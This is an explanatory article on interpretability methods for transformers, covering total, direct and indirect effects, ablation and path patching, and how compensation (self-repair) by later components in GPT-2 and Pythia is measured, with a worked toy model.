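# Direct and total effects in transformers, and freezing downstream components to measure compensation

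## Total, direct and indirect effects in a transformer

In neural network interpretability, the total effect of a component is the change in the network's output when researchers alter that component and let all later components react. The direct effect is the change when they make the same alteration but hold the outputs of all later components at their original values. Both concepts come from epidemiology and causal statistics. They suit transformers, the networks behind current language models, because a transformer adds up the outputs of many parts, and an experimenter can overwrite any of those outputs during a computation. The two effects often differ considerably, and researchers compare them to measure self-repair, the tendency of later parts of a language model to compensate for the loss of an earlier one.

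Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) first ran into compensation in GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, they studied how it completes a text like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the name that is not the subject of the last clause, and they called the task indirect object identification, or IOI. Over 100,000 examples, GPT-2 small preferred the right name 99.3% of the time. Three attention heads, which they named Name Mover Heads, seemed to write the answer by attending strongly to the right name and copying it. When the researchers simulated one of these heads attending perfectly to a name, that name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, against less than 20% for an average head. Yet when they knocked out all three heads at once, the model's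 margin in favour of the right name fell by only 5%.

A drop that small could mean that the Name Mover Heads never mattered much and the evidence about copying was misleading, or that they did contribute much of the answer and other components replaced that contribution once they were gone. Wang and colleagues took the second view because, after the knockout, they found other heads, the Backup Name Mover Heads, pushing the output toward the correct name. But the knockout alone can't show which explanation is right, because it only measures the effect on the final output.

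*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) reports that removing a layer from a 7-billion-parameter model usually hurt the answer less than the loss of that layer's own contribution would by itself. This is surprising because removing a layer takes away its contribution and may also damage later layers that relied on it, so one would expect removal to hurt at least as much.

### What a transformer adds up

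GPT-2 small processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position it scores every token in its vocabulary as a candidate for the next one. Each position has a vector called the residual stream, which starts as an embedding of the token and its place in the text. Twelve layers take this vector as input in turn, and each adds to it. Each layer has twelve attention heads, which move information from earlier positions into the current one, and an MLP, a small feed-forward network that processes each position separately. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) uses "component" for anything that adds its output to the residual stream, from a whole layer down to a single neuron, and for convenience also counts the embedding.

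Components only ever add, so the vector at the end is the sum of everything they wrote. To turn it into scores, the model divides it by a normalisation scale, a single number proportional to the vector's size, and multiplies the result by a matrix called the unembedding. Out comes one number per token, its logit, and a higher logit means a higher probability. Leaving aside a constant that some models include, with S for the normalisation scale:

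logit of token t = (1/S) × the sum, over all components, of (component's output · unembedding direction of t)

If S is held fixed, the logit is a sum of contributions from each component. Direct logit attribution computes each contribution by projecting the component's output onto the unembedding direction of the token in question and dividing by the scale S from the ordinary run. It requires no intervention. In reality, S changes a little whenever a component changes, a complication covered later.

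A raw logit means little by itself, because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. Wang and colleagues therefore use the logit difference, the right name's logit minus the wrong name's, which averages 3.56 in the unaltered model. Rushing and Nanda, like McGrath and colleagues, instead centre the logits so that they average zero and then follow a single token. Rushing and Nanda follow the token that actually comes next in the text, while McGrath and colleagues follow the one the unaltered model ranks highest. Any of these measures can serve as "the output" in what follows, but values from different measures are not comparable.

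### Clean runs and ablated runs

The clean run is the model's ordinary pass over a prompt. In an ablated run, the experimenter replaces one component's output and lets every later component recompute from the altered residual stream. Zero ablation replaces the output with zeros, mean ablation with the component's average output over a reference set of prompts, and resample ablation with the component's output on a different prompt.

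The choice of replacement matters because later components may depend on the usual size of an earlier component's output, even when that output carries nothing specific to the prompt. Replacing it with zeros can therefore disrupt computation that has little to do with the component's function. Wang and colleagues found zero ablation noisy, perhaps for this reason, and used averages over sentences with three unrelated names. The averages preserved the information that a head outputs a name but removed which name it was. Resampling substitutes a vector that the component produces on some other input, but a single draw can be far from typical, and McGrath and colleagues drew from 15 alternative prompts for each ablation.

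Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that these replacements are points on a single scale. They record a unit's value on two prompts with opposite answers. The unit's ordinary value scores +1, its value on the partner prompt scores −1, and the midpoint, which does not distinguish the two answers, scores 0. Any replacement value for that unit falls somewhere on this line. Replacing the unit's value with zero or with the dataset mean gives a score that depends on the data and varies from prompt to prompt. The scale needs a matched pair of prompts, which ordinary text does not supply. But in any ablation, the effect size depends on the replacement as well as the component, so "the effect of this head" is incomplete unless we know what replaced it.

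### The three effects

McGrath and colleagues define the effects by treating the network as a structural causal model, a set of variables each of which is a fixed function of some of the others. The prompt u is set from outside the model and determines every activation and logit. Let Y be the output and Z the component under study, whose value in the clean run is z. The expression do(Z = z′) means replacing Z's value with z′ and computing everything downstream as usual. Y(u | do(Z = z′)) is the resulting output.

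The total effect is the ablated run minus the clean run:

TE = Y(u | do(Z = z′)) − Y(u)

It is negative when the ablation lowers the output. For the direct effect, let M stand for all the other components and m(u) for their values in the clean run:

DE = Y(u | do(Z = z′, M = m(u))) − Y(u)

To measure the direct effect of a component Z, the experimenter changes its output from z to z′ and holds every other component's output at its original value. Z can then affect the logits only through its own addition to the residual stream. If the normalisation scale is also fixed, the other components' contributions cancel when the original logit is subtracted from the new one. The direct effect on a token's logit is therefore the projection of z′ − z onto the token's unembedding direction, divided by the scale. Direct logit attribution is the same calculation applied to z alone. Under zero ablation,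 the two match exactly apart from sign. Under resample ablation, they also differ by the replacement's own direct contribution to the token's logit, which is usually close to zero.

Rushing and Nanda use "direct effect" for a component's contribution in the clean run, whereas the direct effect defined above is the change caused by ablating the component. A helpful head with a direct effect of 0.5 in their sense would therefore have a direct effect of about −0.5 under the definition above.

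A component can have a direct effect on the next-token prediction only if it writes at the position where the model makes that prediction. In the IOI sentence, some heads write at the second "John", recording that the name has occurred before. This information affects the final logits only after a later attention head carries it to the last position, so these heads have exactly zero direct effect on those logits, however much the model depends on them.

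The indirect effect covers what travels by way of other components:

IE = Y(u | do(Z = z, M = m′)) − Y(u)

The indirect effect is the change in output when Z keeps its clean value and the later components take the values m′ that they have in the ablated run. This state is artificial, but it can be built in a network. McGrath and colleagues describe m′ as the components' ablation values, and their formula takes these values from the run on the other prompt, the one that supplied the replacement for Z. The change then reflects every difference between the two prompts, not only the loss of Z. Taking m′ from the ablated run on the original prompt isolates the reaction to the loss of Z and agrees with the older definitions in causal statistics.

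### Where the definitions come from

Those definitions are about patients. Robins and Greenland (1992), in *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects*, asked how to separate the direct effects of an exposure from the effects that an intermediate variable relays. Richardson and Rotnitzky's retrospective, *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2014), illustrates the problem with a trial in which an intervention gets smokers to quit. Quitting lowers the risk of both heart attack and high blood pressure, and the problem is to find how much of the reduction in heart attack risk does not come through blood pressure. Robins and Greenland's "pure direct effect" compares a person's outcome if they quit but their blood pressure stayed as it would have been had they kept smoking with their outcome if they kept smoking. They called the rest of the total effect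 the total indirect effect.

*Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013; first published in 2001) adopted the idea under the name "natural direct effect" and contrasted it with a "controlled" one. Suppose a drug gives people headaches, and people with headaches take aspirin. The controlled direct effect of the drug is measured with everyone's aspirin fixed at one chosen dose, and the natural direct effect with each patient at the dose they would have taken without the drug. Pearl imagines a patient who takes aspirin only when on the drug, and for whom the drug works only together with aspirin. The natural direct effect for this patient is zero, because they take no aspirin without the drug, but the controlled direct effect at a non-zero dose is not zero. The definition above is the natural version, because it holds later components at their clean-run values. Holding them at a dataset average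 would be a controlled version, and could give a different answer for the same head.

Pearl borrows an example from the philosophy of causation that is closer to the puzzle in GPT-2 small. Doctors suspect a contraceptive pill of causing thrombosis. Pregnancy also causes thrombosis, and the pill prevents pregnancy. A study that only compares thrombosis cases among women on and off the pill could find almost no difference, even if the pill itself were clearly harmful, because the pill also prevents the cases that pregnancy would cause. The total effect can therefore be near zero when the direct effect is large, if the indirect effect is about the same size and has the opposite sign.

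Direct and indirect effects are hard to measure in patients because the state "treated, but with the blood pressure of the untreated" does not occur in anybody. Robins and Greenland showed that even a randomised trial in which everyone receives both conditions in turn cannot separate the two effects without special assumptions. This difficulty disappears in a network, where one can run the same prompt twice under identical conditions, save every intermediate value and paste any of them back. The remaining problem is choosing which parts of the network to intervene on. McGrath and colleagues remark that the network's individual parameters have no obvious meaning, and they ablated whole layers while conceding that this was probably too coarse.

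### What counts as the treatment

In everything above, the ablated component corresponds to the drug, the later components to the aspirin, and the prompt, which stays the same throughout, to the patient. McGrath and colleagues use this mapping, and it suits questions about compensation, which concern how the rest of the model responds when a component is ablated.

Much of the literature on activation patching, the practice of pasting activations from one run into another, assigns the roles of treatment and mediator differently. The prompt is the treatment, "clean" in one condition and "corrupted" in the other, and the component is the mediator. The indirect effect is then the part of the prompt's influence that passes through the component. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) define this version formally in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*. The usual way to estimate it is to run the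 model on the clean prompt, replace the component's activation with its value on the corrupted prompt, and let the rest of the model recompute. This is the same procedure as a resample ablation, so their natural indirect effect of a head equals the total effect of ablating it, as defined above, with the sign reversed. For head 9.9, one of the three Name Mover Heads in GPT-2 small, they report a natural indirect effect of 0.294 in logit difference, averaged over 1,000 prompt pairs, which corresponds to a total effect of −0.294 under the definitions above.

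The other terms change meaning too. In their scheme, a "direct" effect is whatever reaches the output by routes that avoid the component altogether, so it measures the rest of the model rather than the head. Terms vary even within the causal tradition. Pearl measures the indirect effect with the treatment at its reference level, whereas Vaidyanathan and colleagues follow a later convention that measures it with the treatment applied and calls Pearl's quantity the pure indirect effect. The two agree only if there is no interaction, meaning that the mediator's effect does not depend on the treatment. When a paper reports that a head has a large indirect effect, it is safest to check which runs the paper subtracted.

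### A toy model

A model small enough to check by hand illustrates the definitions. It has one position, and all its numbers are contributions to the logit of the correct token. A constant term, representing the embedding and the early layers, writes 1.0. Head A writes 2.0. A later head, B, writes 0.3 when A is working normally and 0.9 when A is removed. An MLP after B, called E, writes −0.5 times whatever A writes. The normalisation scale is fixed at 1.

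In the clean run E writes −1.0, and the logit is 1.0 + 2.0 + 0.3 − 1.0 = 2.3. The table gives the same sum for the three altered states used in the definitions, with zero ablation of A.

| | Clean run | A zeroed, B and E react | A zeroed, B and E at clean values | A intact, B and E at ablated-run values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constants | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Head A | 2.0 | 0 | 0 | 2.0 |
| Head B | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
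| MLP E | −1.0 | 0 | −1.0 | 0 |
| Logit | 2.3 | 1.9 | 0.3 | 3.9 |
| Change from clean | | −0.4 (total) | −2.0 (direct) | +1.6 (indirect) |

A's own contribution is 2.0 logits, the largest in the model, but zeroing A lowers the output by only 0.4. The other 1.6 is offset by B, which writes 0.6 more than before, and E, which stops subtracting 1.0. Ranking components only by the effect of zeroing them would therefore put A well below the constants.

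The direct and indirect effects add up to the total here (−2.0 + 1.6 = −0.4), but this is not true in general. Pearl proved that the total effect equals the direct effect minus the indirect effect of the reverse change, from ablated back to clean. To get the reverse effect in the toy model, we keep A at zero and move B and E from their ablated-run values to their clean ones. This takes the logit from 1.9 to 0.3, a change of −1.6, and −2.0 − (−1.6) is again −0.4. The forward and reverse indirect effects are equal and opposite because the logit is a plain sum, so the later components' writes add the same amount whether A is there or not. If the scale depended on everything written to the stream, or the output were some other nonlinear function of the stream, the two indirect effects could differ in size, and then the direct and indirect effects would not add up to the total.

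Subtracting the direct effect from the total effect avoids the problem without assuming that effects are additive. The difference compares two states that both have A removed, one where the later components react and one where they don't. This is Robins and Greenland's total indirect effect. In the toy model it is 1.9 − 0.3 = 1.6.

B and E produce their shares of that 1.6 in different ways. B does more of the work that A was doing, like the backup heads in the IOI task. E was already counteracting A, which researchers call erasure, and it stops doing so when A is ablated. Rushing and Nanda call this response anti-erasure. McGrath and colleagues describe the extreme form of each in a toy model. With complete erasure, a later part cancels everything the earlier one writes, so the output is zero both before and after the ablation. With complete self-repair, a later part writes nothing until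 the earlier one is ablated and then supplies the full amount, so the output stays correct. The total effect is zero in both cases, even though the earlier part never affected the output in the first case and supplied all of it before the ablation in the second.

Ahmad and colleagues think the erasing kind is the normal case. On a true-or-false task in four mid-sized language models, they gradually reduced the signal in one or two key neurons and measured the effect on 81 later units, chosen because the tokens they promote or suppress include words for truth or falsity. In 68 of these units, the contribution changed linearly with the amount of signal removed, at least within the range of values that occur naturally, and in 52 of those 68 it moved in the opposite direction to the signal. On this account, later units already oppose the signal in the clean run, and the ablation reduces that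 opposition rather than switching on any new unit.

E fits that description by design, with a fixed coefficient of −0.5. B might fit it too. Its values, 0.3 with A at full strength and 0.9 with A at zero, lie on the line 0.9 − 0.3 × A, but B would write the same values if it were a true backup whose output changed only when A was almost gone. We therefore can't distinguish the two cases by removing A completely. Setting A to 1.0 could distinguish them, because B would write 0.6 if it followed the line and 0.3 if it were a backup.

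## Path patching with downstream components frozen

In the third column of the toy table, A is gone while B and E keep their clean values, a state that no ordinary run of a model produces. Wang and colleagues created such states in GPT-2 small with a procedure they called path patching. They wanted to know which attention heads affect the logits directly and which act through other heads. Ablating a head can't separate the two, because it changes the input to the unembedding and to every later head at once. Path patching changes a head's output along chosen routes and keeps it at its clean value along all others.

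### Four forward passes

Path patching uses an original prompt, which is the one under study, and a new prompt, which supplies replacement values. The sender is the head whose influence the experimenter measures, and the receivers are the points in the network where the experimenter lets that influence arrive. In the IOI study, the new prompt was a sentence with three unrelated names, the same kind of sentence used to compute the averages for mean ablation.

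```
new  = activations of all components on the new prompt        # pass A
orig = activations of all components on the original prompt   # pass B

run the original prompt again, with                           # pass C
    sender's output           = new[sender]
    every other head's output = orig[that head]
    MLPs and layer norms recomputed
saved = the value arriving at each receiver during this run

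run the original prompt again, with                           # pass D
    each receiver             = its saved value
    everything else recomputed

effect = metric(pass D) - metric(pass B)
```

Passes A and B only collect values, and pass C isolates the route. Wang and colleagues use "freezing" a component to mean pasting in the value it had on the same prompt before any edit. Freezing keeps the heads after the sender from reacting to the edit, while heads before the sender would compute the same values anyway.

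Suppose the sender is head 0.1 (layer 0, head 1, counting from zero) and the receivers are heads 2.0 and 3.1. In an ordinary ablation, changing the output of 0.1 would alter the outputs of the layer 1 heads, which would in turn alter the input of 2.0. Freezing the layer 1 heads removes this indirect effect. The receivers are frozen too. The experimenter records the input that 2.0 receives but has 2.0 write its clean output, so the input recorded for 3.1 doesn't include any response by 2.0 to the change.

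Pass D is necessary because the frozen heads in pass C would stop the change from travelling any further. The experimenter reruns the original prompt, inserts the saved values at the receivers, and lets everything after them recompute.

This procedure freezes only attention heads. Wang and colleagues recomputed the MLPs and layer norms in pass C and counted a route through an MLP as a direct path from one head to another. Their "direct effect" is therefore broader than the one defined earlier, in which every other component keeps its clean value.

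Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, ran the same four passes on GPT-2 medium, a larger version of GPT-2 small, and also recomputed the MLPs. They used a different kind of replacement prompt, which contains the same two names as the original prompt and differs only in who gives the ring, so the right answer to one is the wrong answer to the other.

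Passes A and B can be reused for every sender, but C and D must be rerun for each one. Testing all 144 heads of GPT-2 small against one set of receivers therefore takes 2 + 2 × 144 = 290 passes for a single pair of prompts, and Wang and colleagues averaged over more than 200 pairs.

### Receivers at the output and inside the network

To measure a head's direct effect on the logits, the experimenter takes the end of the residual stream as the receiver. Only the final layer norm and the unembedding come after that point, so pass C yields the logits and pass D is unnecessary. The IOI study started with this measurement, and the heads whose replacement lowered the logit difference most were the Name Mover Heads.

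The receiver can also be the query, key or value input of a later attention head. A head uses the residual stream to compute a query at the position where it writes, and a key and a value at that position and every earlier one. The match between the query and each key determines how strongly the head attends to each position, and the head's output is the sum of the values, weighted by attention. An earlier head can therefore change where a later head attends, through the query or the keys, or what it copies from there, through the values. Path patching treats the three inputs as separate receivers. Wang and colleagues used path patching to work backwards, first finding the heads that act on the logits, then the heads that act on the queries of those heads, and so on.

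*Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) uses a related form of freezing to make the same distinction. It holds the attention weights fixed to separate all paths that run through them from the paths that run through the values.

Merullo and colleagues used a separate experiment to confirm a path patching result about queries. In their second task, the prompt describes three coloured objects and asks for the colour of one. GPT-2 medium always answered with one of the three colours but was right only 49.6% of the time. Path patching to the queries of the heads that copy the answer picked out three heads in layers 11 and 12. These heads mostly attended to the name of the object in the question and to the word "color", which suggested that they determine what the copying heads attend to. When the researchers blocked the three heads from attending to the question, accuracy fell to 35%, about what a random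 choice among three colours would give. Blocking three randomly chosen heads from the same layers left it at 49.9%. The second experiment was needed because path patching alone, as *The Same But Different* (2024) notes, identifies which heads are important but not what they do.

When the receiver is an internal query, key or value, path patching measures the total effect of altering that one input, not a direct effect on the logits. Everything after the receiver is live in pass D, so the result includes any compensation by later heads. The result excludes later reactions only when the receiver is the end of the residual stream.

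### Only the final position has a direct effect

As noted earlier, the heads that write at the second "John" have no direct effect on the next-token logits. MLPs and layer norms process each position separately, so only attention can carry a change from one position to another, and path patching to the logits freezes every head that could bring the change to the last position. This holds even if the MLPs and the normalisation scale are free to change.

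To trace a head that acts through later heads, the experimenter has to choose a receiver inside the network. Wang and colleagues did this to measure how heads writing at the second "John" affect the values that later heads read from that position.

### Giving each path its own input

The four-pass procedure handles one sender and the routes leading straight from it to the receivers. Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended it to any set of paths from input to output, in any network whose computation can be drawn as a graph without cycles. Their example is a network with two layers, f0 and f1, each of which adds its output to its input:

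A(x) = f0(x) + x

G(x) = f1(A(x)) + A(x)

The input x reaches the output by four routes. It can go through both layers, through either one alone, or through neither. In the ordinary graph these routes share nodes, so one cannot change what travels along one of them without disturbing another. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues rewrite the graph so that whenever two later nodes use the same result, each gets its own copy of the calculation that produced it. The graph becomes a tree, with one copy of the input per path:

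G(x0, x1, x2, x3) = f1(f0(x3) + x2) + f0(x1) + x0

If all four copies hold the same text, the tree gives the same output as the original network. But the experimenter can give some copies a reference input, r, and others a counterfactual input, c. Each effect of replacing f0's output with its value on c corresponds to a different choice of which copies receive c.

| Effect of replacing f0's output | Copies that receive c | Change in the output |
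|---|---|---|
| Total | x1 and x3 | f0(c) − f0(r) + f1(f0(c) + r) − f1(f0(r) + r) |
| Direct | x1 | f0(c) − f0(r) |
| Indirect | x3 | f1(f0(c) + r) − f1(f0(r) + r) |

Freezing f1 at its clean output is a shorter way to get the same result as giving the reference input to x2 and x3, the two copies that feed it.

Pearl had already defined effects along chosen paths in causal models. In his example, X influences Z and W, Z influences W and Y, and W influences Y. To isolate the path from X through Z and W to Y, he changes the inputs to each function, because Z and W both have to vary and so can't be held constant. The function for W gets the new value of Z but the old value of X, and the function for Y gets the new value of W but the old value of Z. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues show that their patched output is a deterministic version of this path-specific effect. In Pearl's example, data on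 patients cannot identify the effect, even under his most favourable assumptions about the causal model.

The number of paths doubles with each layer that has a skip connection. GPT-2 small has 12 attention layers and 12 MLPs, so it has 2^24, or about 16.8 million, paths before counting separate heads or token positions. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues keep the calculation manageable by giving the same counterfactual input to all the paths they patch, so the software computes each repeated term once.

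Another reason to reuse one counterfactual input is to keep the patched activations realistic. Suppose three components compute the same function and a later one averages their outputs. If all three receive the same counterfactual text, the average is a value the network could produce on real text. If each receives a different text, the average may be a value that never occurs otherwise, and later layers may respond to it in unusual ways.

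Whether paths are patched with the same text also matters for erasure. Suppose a layer writes roughly the negative of its input, so that the path through the layer and the path around it cancel. Patching either path alone changes the output a great deal, which makes each look important. If the experimenter patches both with the same text, they still cancel and the output barely changes. A component that a later one erases has a large direct effect for the same reason, because freezing the later component keeps its cancelling term in place after the output it cancelled is gone.

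#### Patching the paths that should not matter

Wang and colleagues patched a path they suspected was important and looked for a drop in performance. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues instead named a set of important paths, patched all the others, and measured how far the output departed from the original model's. A small departure means the named paths are sufficient to account for the behaviour on that dataset.

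They applied this to induction heads in a two-layer model made only of attention layers. Induction heads continue a repeated pattern. For example, they help the model predict "athan" after "Nathan and Mary went to the store. N". A common account holds that an induction head reads the token it attends to straight from the embedding and copies it. To test this account, they fed random text to every path that reached the induction heads' values through a first-layer head. A score of 100% meant the same loss as the original model on every token, and 0% meant doing no better than a hypothesis that the induction heads don't matter at all. The copying account scored 64.1%. The score rose to 86.2% when they also kept the part of the first-layer heads' outputs that depended on the copied token itself. Ablating whole first-layer heads would not have allowed this comparison, because those heads also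 feed the induction heads' queries and keys.

A sufficiency test can miss redundant components. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues imagine a behaviour decided by a majority vote among identical components. Any set of paths that includes a majority of these components accounts for the output perfectly, so the test gives no reason to include the rest, although they take part in every vote.

### Direct effects without a third pass

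Path patching to the logits becomes much simpler if the frozen set includes every component except the sender, MLPs as well as heads, and if the normalisation scale also stays at its clean value. The result is then the projection onto the unembedding given earlier for the direct effect, and the proof takes only a few lines. With c_i for the output of component i at the last position in the clean run, w for the token's unembedding direction and b for a constant, the earlier formula for a logit reads

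L = (1/S) × (sum over all i of c_i) · w + b

This step relies on the final residual stream being a sum. GPT-2's layer norm also subtracts the vector's mean and multiplies by learned gains. Both operations are linear, so w can include them, and b can include the learned offset.

Now replace the sender's output c_h with c_h′, its output on the new prompt:

L′ = (1/S) × (c_h′ + sum over all i other than h of c_i) · w + b

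This line uses the freezing. Components before the sender keep their values because nothing earlier in the network depends on it, and components after the sender keep theirs because the experimenter holds them there. The same S appears in both lines because the scale is frozen too. Subtracting the first line from the second removes b and every component except the sender:

L′ − L = (1/S) × (c_h′ − c_h) · w

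The right-hand side is the sender's direct logit attribution on the new prompt minus its attribution on the original one, both at the clean scale. McGrath and colleagues derive the same identity for whole layers. Passes A and B provide every term on the right-hand side, so two passes give the direct effects of all components. Freezing by hand would take one more pass per head, or 1,200 more for GPT-2 XL. The identity can also be used to test path-patching code, because with everything frozen the patched result must match the right-hand side up to rounding error.

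Recomputing the MLPs after the sender adds their changes to the difference, and recomputing the layer norm scale stops the contributions of all the other components from cancelling. How much this matters varies by case. Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, first projected component outputs onto the unembedding without a layer norm, then repeated the measurement by patching the direct paths to the logits with the layer norm applied. The second results differed only in magnitude and led to the same conclusions. *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) subtracts a component's output from the final residual stream, adds its output from the other run, and then applies the final layer norm. This amounts to freezing everything except the last scale, and it also needs no further pass through the layers.

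The formula implies that the direct effect of replacing several heads together is the sum of their separate direct effects, which is generally untrue of total effects. It also implies that the average direct effect over many replacement prompts depends only on the average replacement vector, so resample ablation and mean ablation over the same prompts give the same average direct effect. Total effects can differ between the two methods because later components respond to each replacement individually.

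The formula also shows that the size of the result depends on the new prompt. For example, a head might add 1 logit to the margin of the right name over the wrong one. If the new prompt uses unrelated names, as in the IOI study, the head's replacement output adds roughly nothing to that margin, so the direct effect is about −1. If the new prompt swaps the names' roles, as in Merullo and colleagues' prompts, the replacement output favors the other name by about 1 logit, so the direct effect is about −2, even though the head is equally important in both cases.

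The result is exact for logits and for anything linear in them, including the difference between two logits and a logit centred on the average. For a probability or a loss, one can calculate the changed logits from the formula and then convert them, again without an extra pass. But the effect on a probability is not a simple projection, and the effects of several heads do not add.

### Why direct and indirect effects add up

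With the scale fixed, the indirect effect takes a similar form. Let c_j be a later component's output in the clean run and c_j″ its output when the sender is replaced and everything after it reacts. The three effects are:

TE = (1/S) × (c_h′ − c_h + sum over later j of (c_j″ − c_j)) · w

DE = (1/S) × (c_h′ − c_h) · w

IE = (1/S) × (sum over later j of (c_j″ − c_j)) · w

The first line is the sum of the other two, so the total effect exactly equals the direct effect plus the indirect effect. The proof again relies on the residual stream being a sum and requires the same S in all runs, including the ablated run, where the model would normally recompute it. It also requires c_j″ to come from the ablated run on the original prompt, so the equality does not hold for McGrath and colleagues' version of the indirect effect, which uses values from the new prompt.

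Pearl obtained the same additive rule for linear models, where reversing a change reverses its effect. A transformer is far from linear, but the proof requires linearity only in the last step, from the components' outputs to the logits. The later components can respond to the loss of the sender in any way, including with thresholds or sudden switches, because the formula uses only their resulting outputs, c_j″.

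The total effect can be a very nonlinear function of what the sender writes, even without normalisation. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) describes GPT-2 models fine-tuned to run without layer norm, so they have no scale to freeze. The researchers tested whether attribution patching, a linear estimate of the total effect of replacing an activation, became more accurate in the GPT-2 small version. It did not, and they concluded that other nonlinearities were probably responsible for the errors.

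When the output is not a sum of the components' contributions, the direct and indirect effects need not add up to the total effect. Suppose the toy model's vocabulary has only two tokens and the logits in the earlier table are the margin between them. The clean margin of 2.3 then gives the correct token a probability of 0.909. With A removed and the later components free to change, the margin is 1.9 and the probability 0.870, a total effect of about −0.04. With A removed and the later components frozen, the margin is 0.3 and the probability 0.574, a direct effect of about −0.33. With A intact and the later components at their ablated-run values, the margin is 3.9 and the probability 0.980, an indirect effect of about +0.07. The direct and indirect effects sum to −0.26, compared with the total effect of −0.04. The later components add 1.6 logits to the margin whether or not A is present, but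 this raises the probability by about 0.30 when A is missing and by only 0.07 when A is present, because the probability is then already close to 1.

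## Turning the gap into a measure of compensation

When the output is a logit, the total effect minus the direct effect is what the later components add in response to the ablation, plus a correction for the normalisation scale. Rushing and Nanda use this difference, the gap, as their measure of self-repair:

self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

Δlogit is the total effect of ablating a head on the correct token's logit, and ΔDE, the change in the head's own contribution, is the direct effect. For example, if a head contributes 0.5 to the correct token's logit, ablating it gives a ΔDE of about −0.5. If the logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair is Δlogit − ΔDE = −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

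In the toy model, the formula gives −0.4 − (−2.0) = 1.6, of which 0.6 comes from head B and 1.0 from MLP E. The measurement requires a clean run, a run on the other text, and one ablated run per head.

When the direct and indirect effects do not add up to the total effect, the gap also contains an interaction term, which Vaidyanathan and colleagues separate out for activation patching. In the earlier example with probabilities, the interaction makes up 0.224 of the 0.295 gap, which is a good reason to measure in logits.

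### Which components fill the gap

To divide the gap among later components, researchers read each one's direct contribution twice, in the clean run and in the ablated run, and take the difference. McGrath and colleagues add up these differences and call the sum the compensatory effect:

CE = sum over all later layers of (contribution in the ablated run − contribution in the clean run)

The sum covers attention layers and MLPs. When they ablate the attention in layer 18, the sum includes that layer's MLP, which comes after attention in their model. In some other models, including the Pythia family that Rushing and Nanda studied, a layer's attention heads and MLP read the same input, so the MLP can't react to a head in its own layer and the sum has to start one layer later.

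The compensatory effect equals the gap if the normalisation scale does not change. To see what happens when it does, keep L for the clean logit and b for the constant, and let S″ be the scale in the ablated run, L″ the logit in that run, and L* the logit that the same component outputs would give at the clean scale S. The earlier derivation with a fixed scale applies to L*, so L* − L is the direct effect plus the compensatory effect. The total effect is L″ − L, which equals (L* − L) + (L″ − L*). Taking away the direct effect gives

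gap = CE + (L″ − L*), where L″ − L* = (S/S″ − 1) × (L* − b)

The leftover, L″ − L*, is the part of the gap that no later component wrote. If the scale in the toy model fell from 1 to 0.95 after the ablation, the ablated logit would be 1.9/0.95 = 2.0 instead of 1.9. The gap would be 1.7, the later components would still account for 1.6, and the leftover would be 0.1. The leftover is proportional to the whole logit rather than to the ablated head's contribution, so it can be sizeable even for a head that contributes little.

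Rushing and Nanda subtract the summed changes of the later heads and the later MLPs from the gap and attribute the remainder to the final normalisation. McGrath and colleagues' compensatory effect has no normalisation term, so the two measures can differ for the same ablation.

This accounting works only if both readings use the clean scale. Reading the ablated run at its own scale would make the toy model's constant term appear to rise from 1.0 to about 1.05, although nothing in the network had changed it.

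### Shares of the repair

McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, turned the changes into percentages. They were studying head 10.7 of GPT-2 small. When earlier components predict a token that has already appeared in the text, this head attends to the earlier occurrence and lowers the token's logit. In the IOI task it therefore pushes against "Mary", as does head 11.10. The researchers ablated the three Name Mover Heads together and recorded each later head's contribution to the logit difference before the ablation (x) and after it (y). The share of component c is

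(y_c − x_c) / sum over all later components i of (y_i − x_i)

Heads 10.7 and 11.10 together had a share of 39%. In the toy model, B's share is 0.6/1.6, or 37.5%, and E's is 62.5%.

They also plotted y against x, where a head on the line y = x did not react to the ablation and a head above it took part in the repair. The value of x helps distinguish backup from anti-erasure, which a share cannot do. Heads 10.7 and 11.10 start well below zero and rise because they have less to suppress. The backup heads have no large negative contribution in the clean run and write more for the right name after the ablation. The attention patterns fit this reading, since the suppressing heads attend more to a name when a Name Mover Head predicts it, while the backup heads attend to it less.

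But the sign of x depends on how finely one divides the model. Rushing and Nanda ablated a head just before the last MLP in a small Pythia model and looked at the texts where that MLP repaired the most. The MLP as a whole nearly always contributed positively to the correct token in the clean run, but the single neuron that repaired the most typically contributed negatively, and less negatively after the ablation. Measured by layer, the repair would look like a helpful component doing more, even though much of it is anti-erasure in individual neurons. A negative x also doesn't prove erasure, because Rushing and Nanda reserve the word for cases where the earlier component causes the later one's opposition. If something further upstream drives both, ablating the earlier component leaves the opposition in place.

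Percentages of a net sum can also exceed 100% or be negative when components change in opposite directions. Suppose the toy model had another late component, F, that wrote 0.8 less after the ablation. The sum would be 0.6 + 1.0 − 0.8 = 0.8, and the shares would be 75% for B, 125% for E and −100% for F. Rushing and Nanda saw this with neurons. The largest contributions to repair can add up to well over 100% because many other neurons each offset a little of it. They suspect that about 40% of the neurons in the last MLP change by small amounts that mostly cancel.

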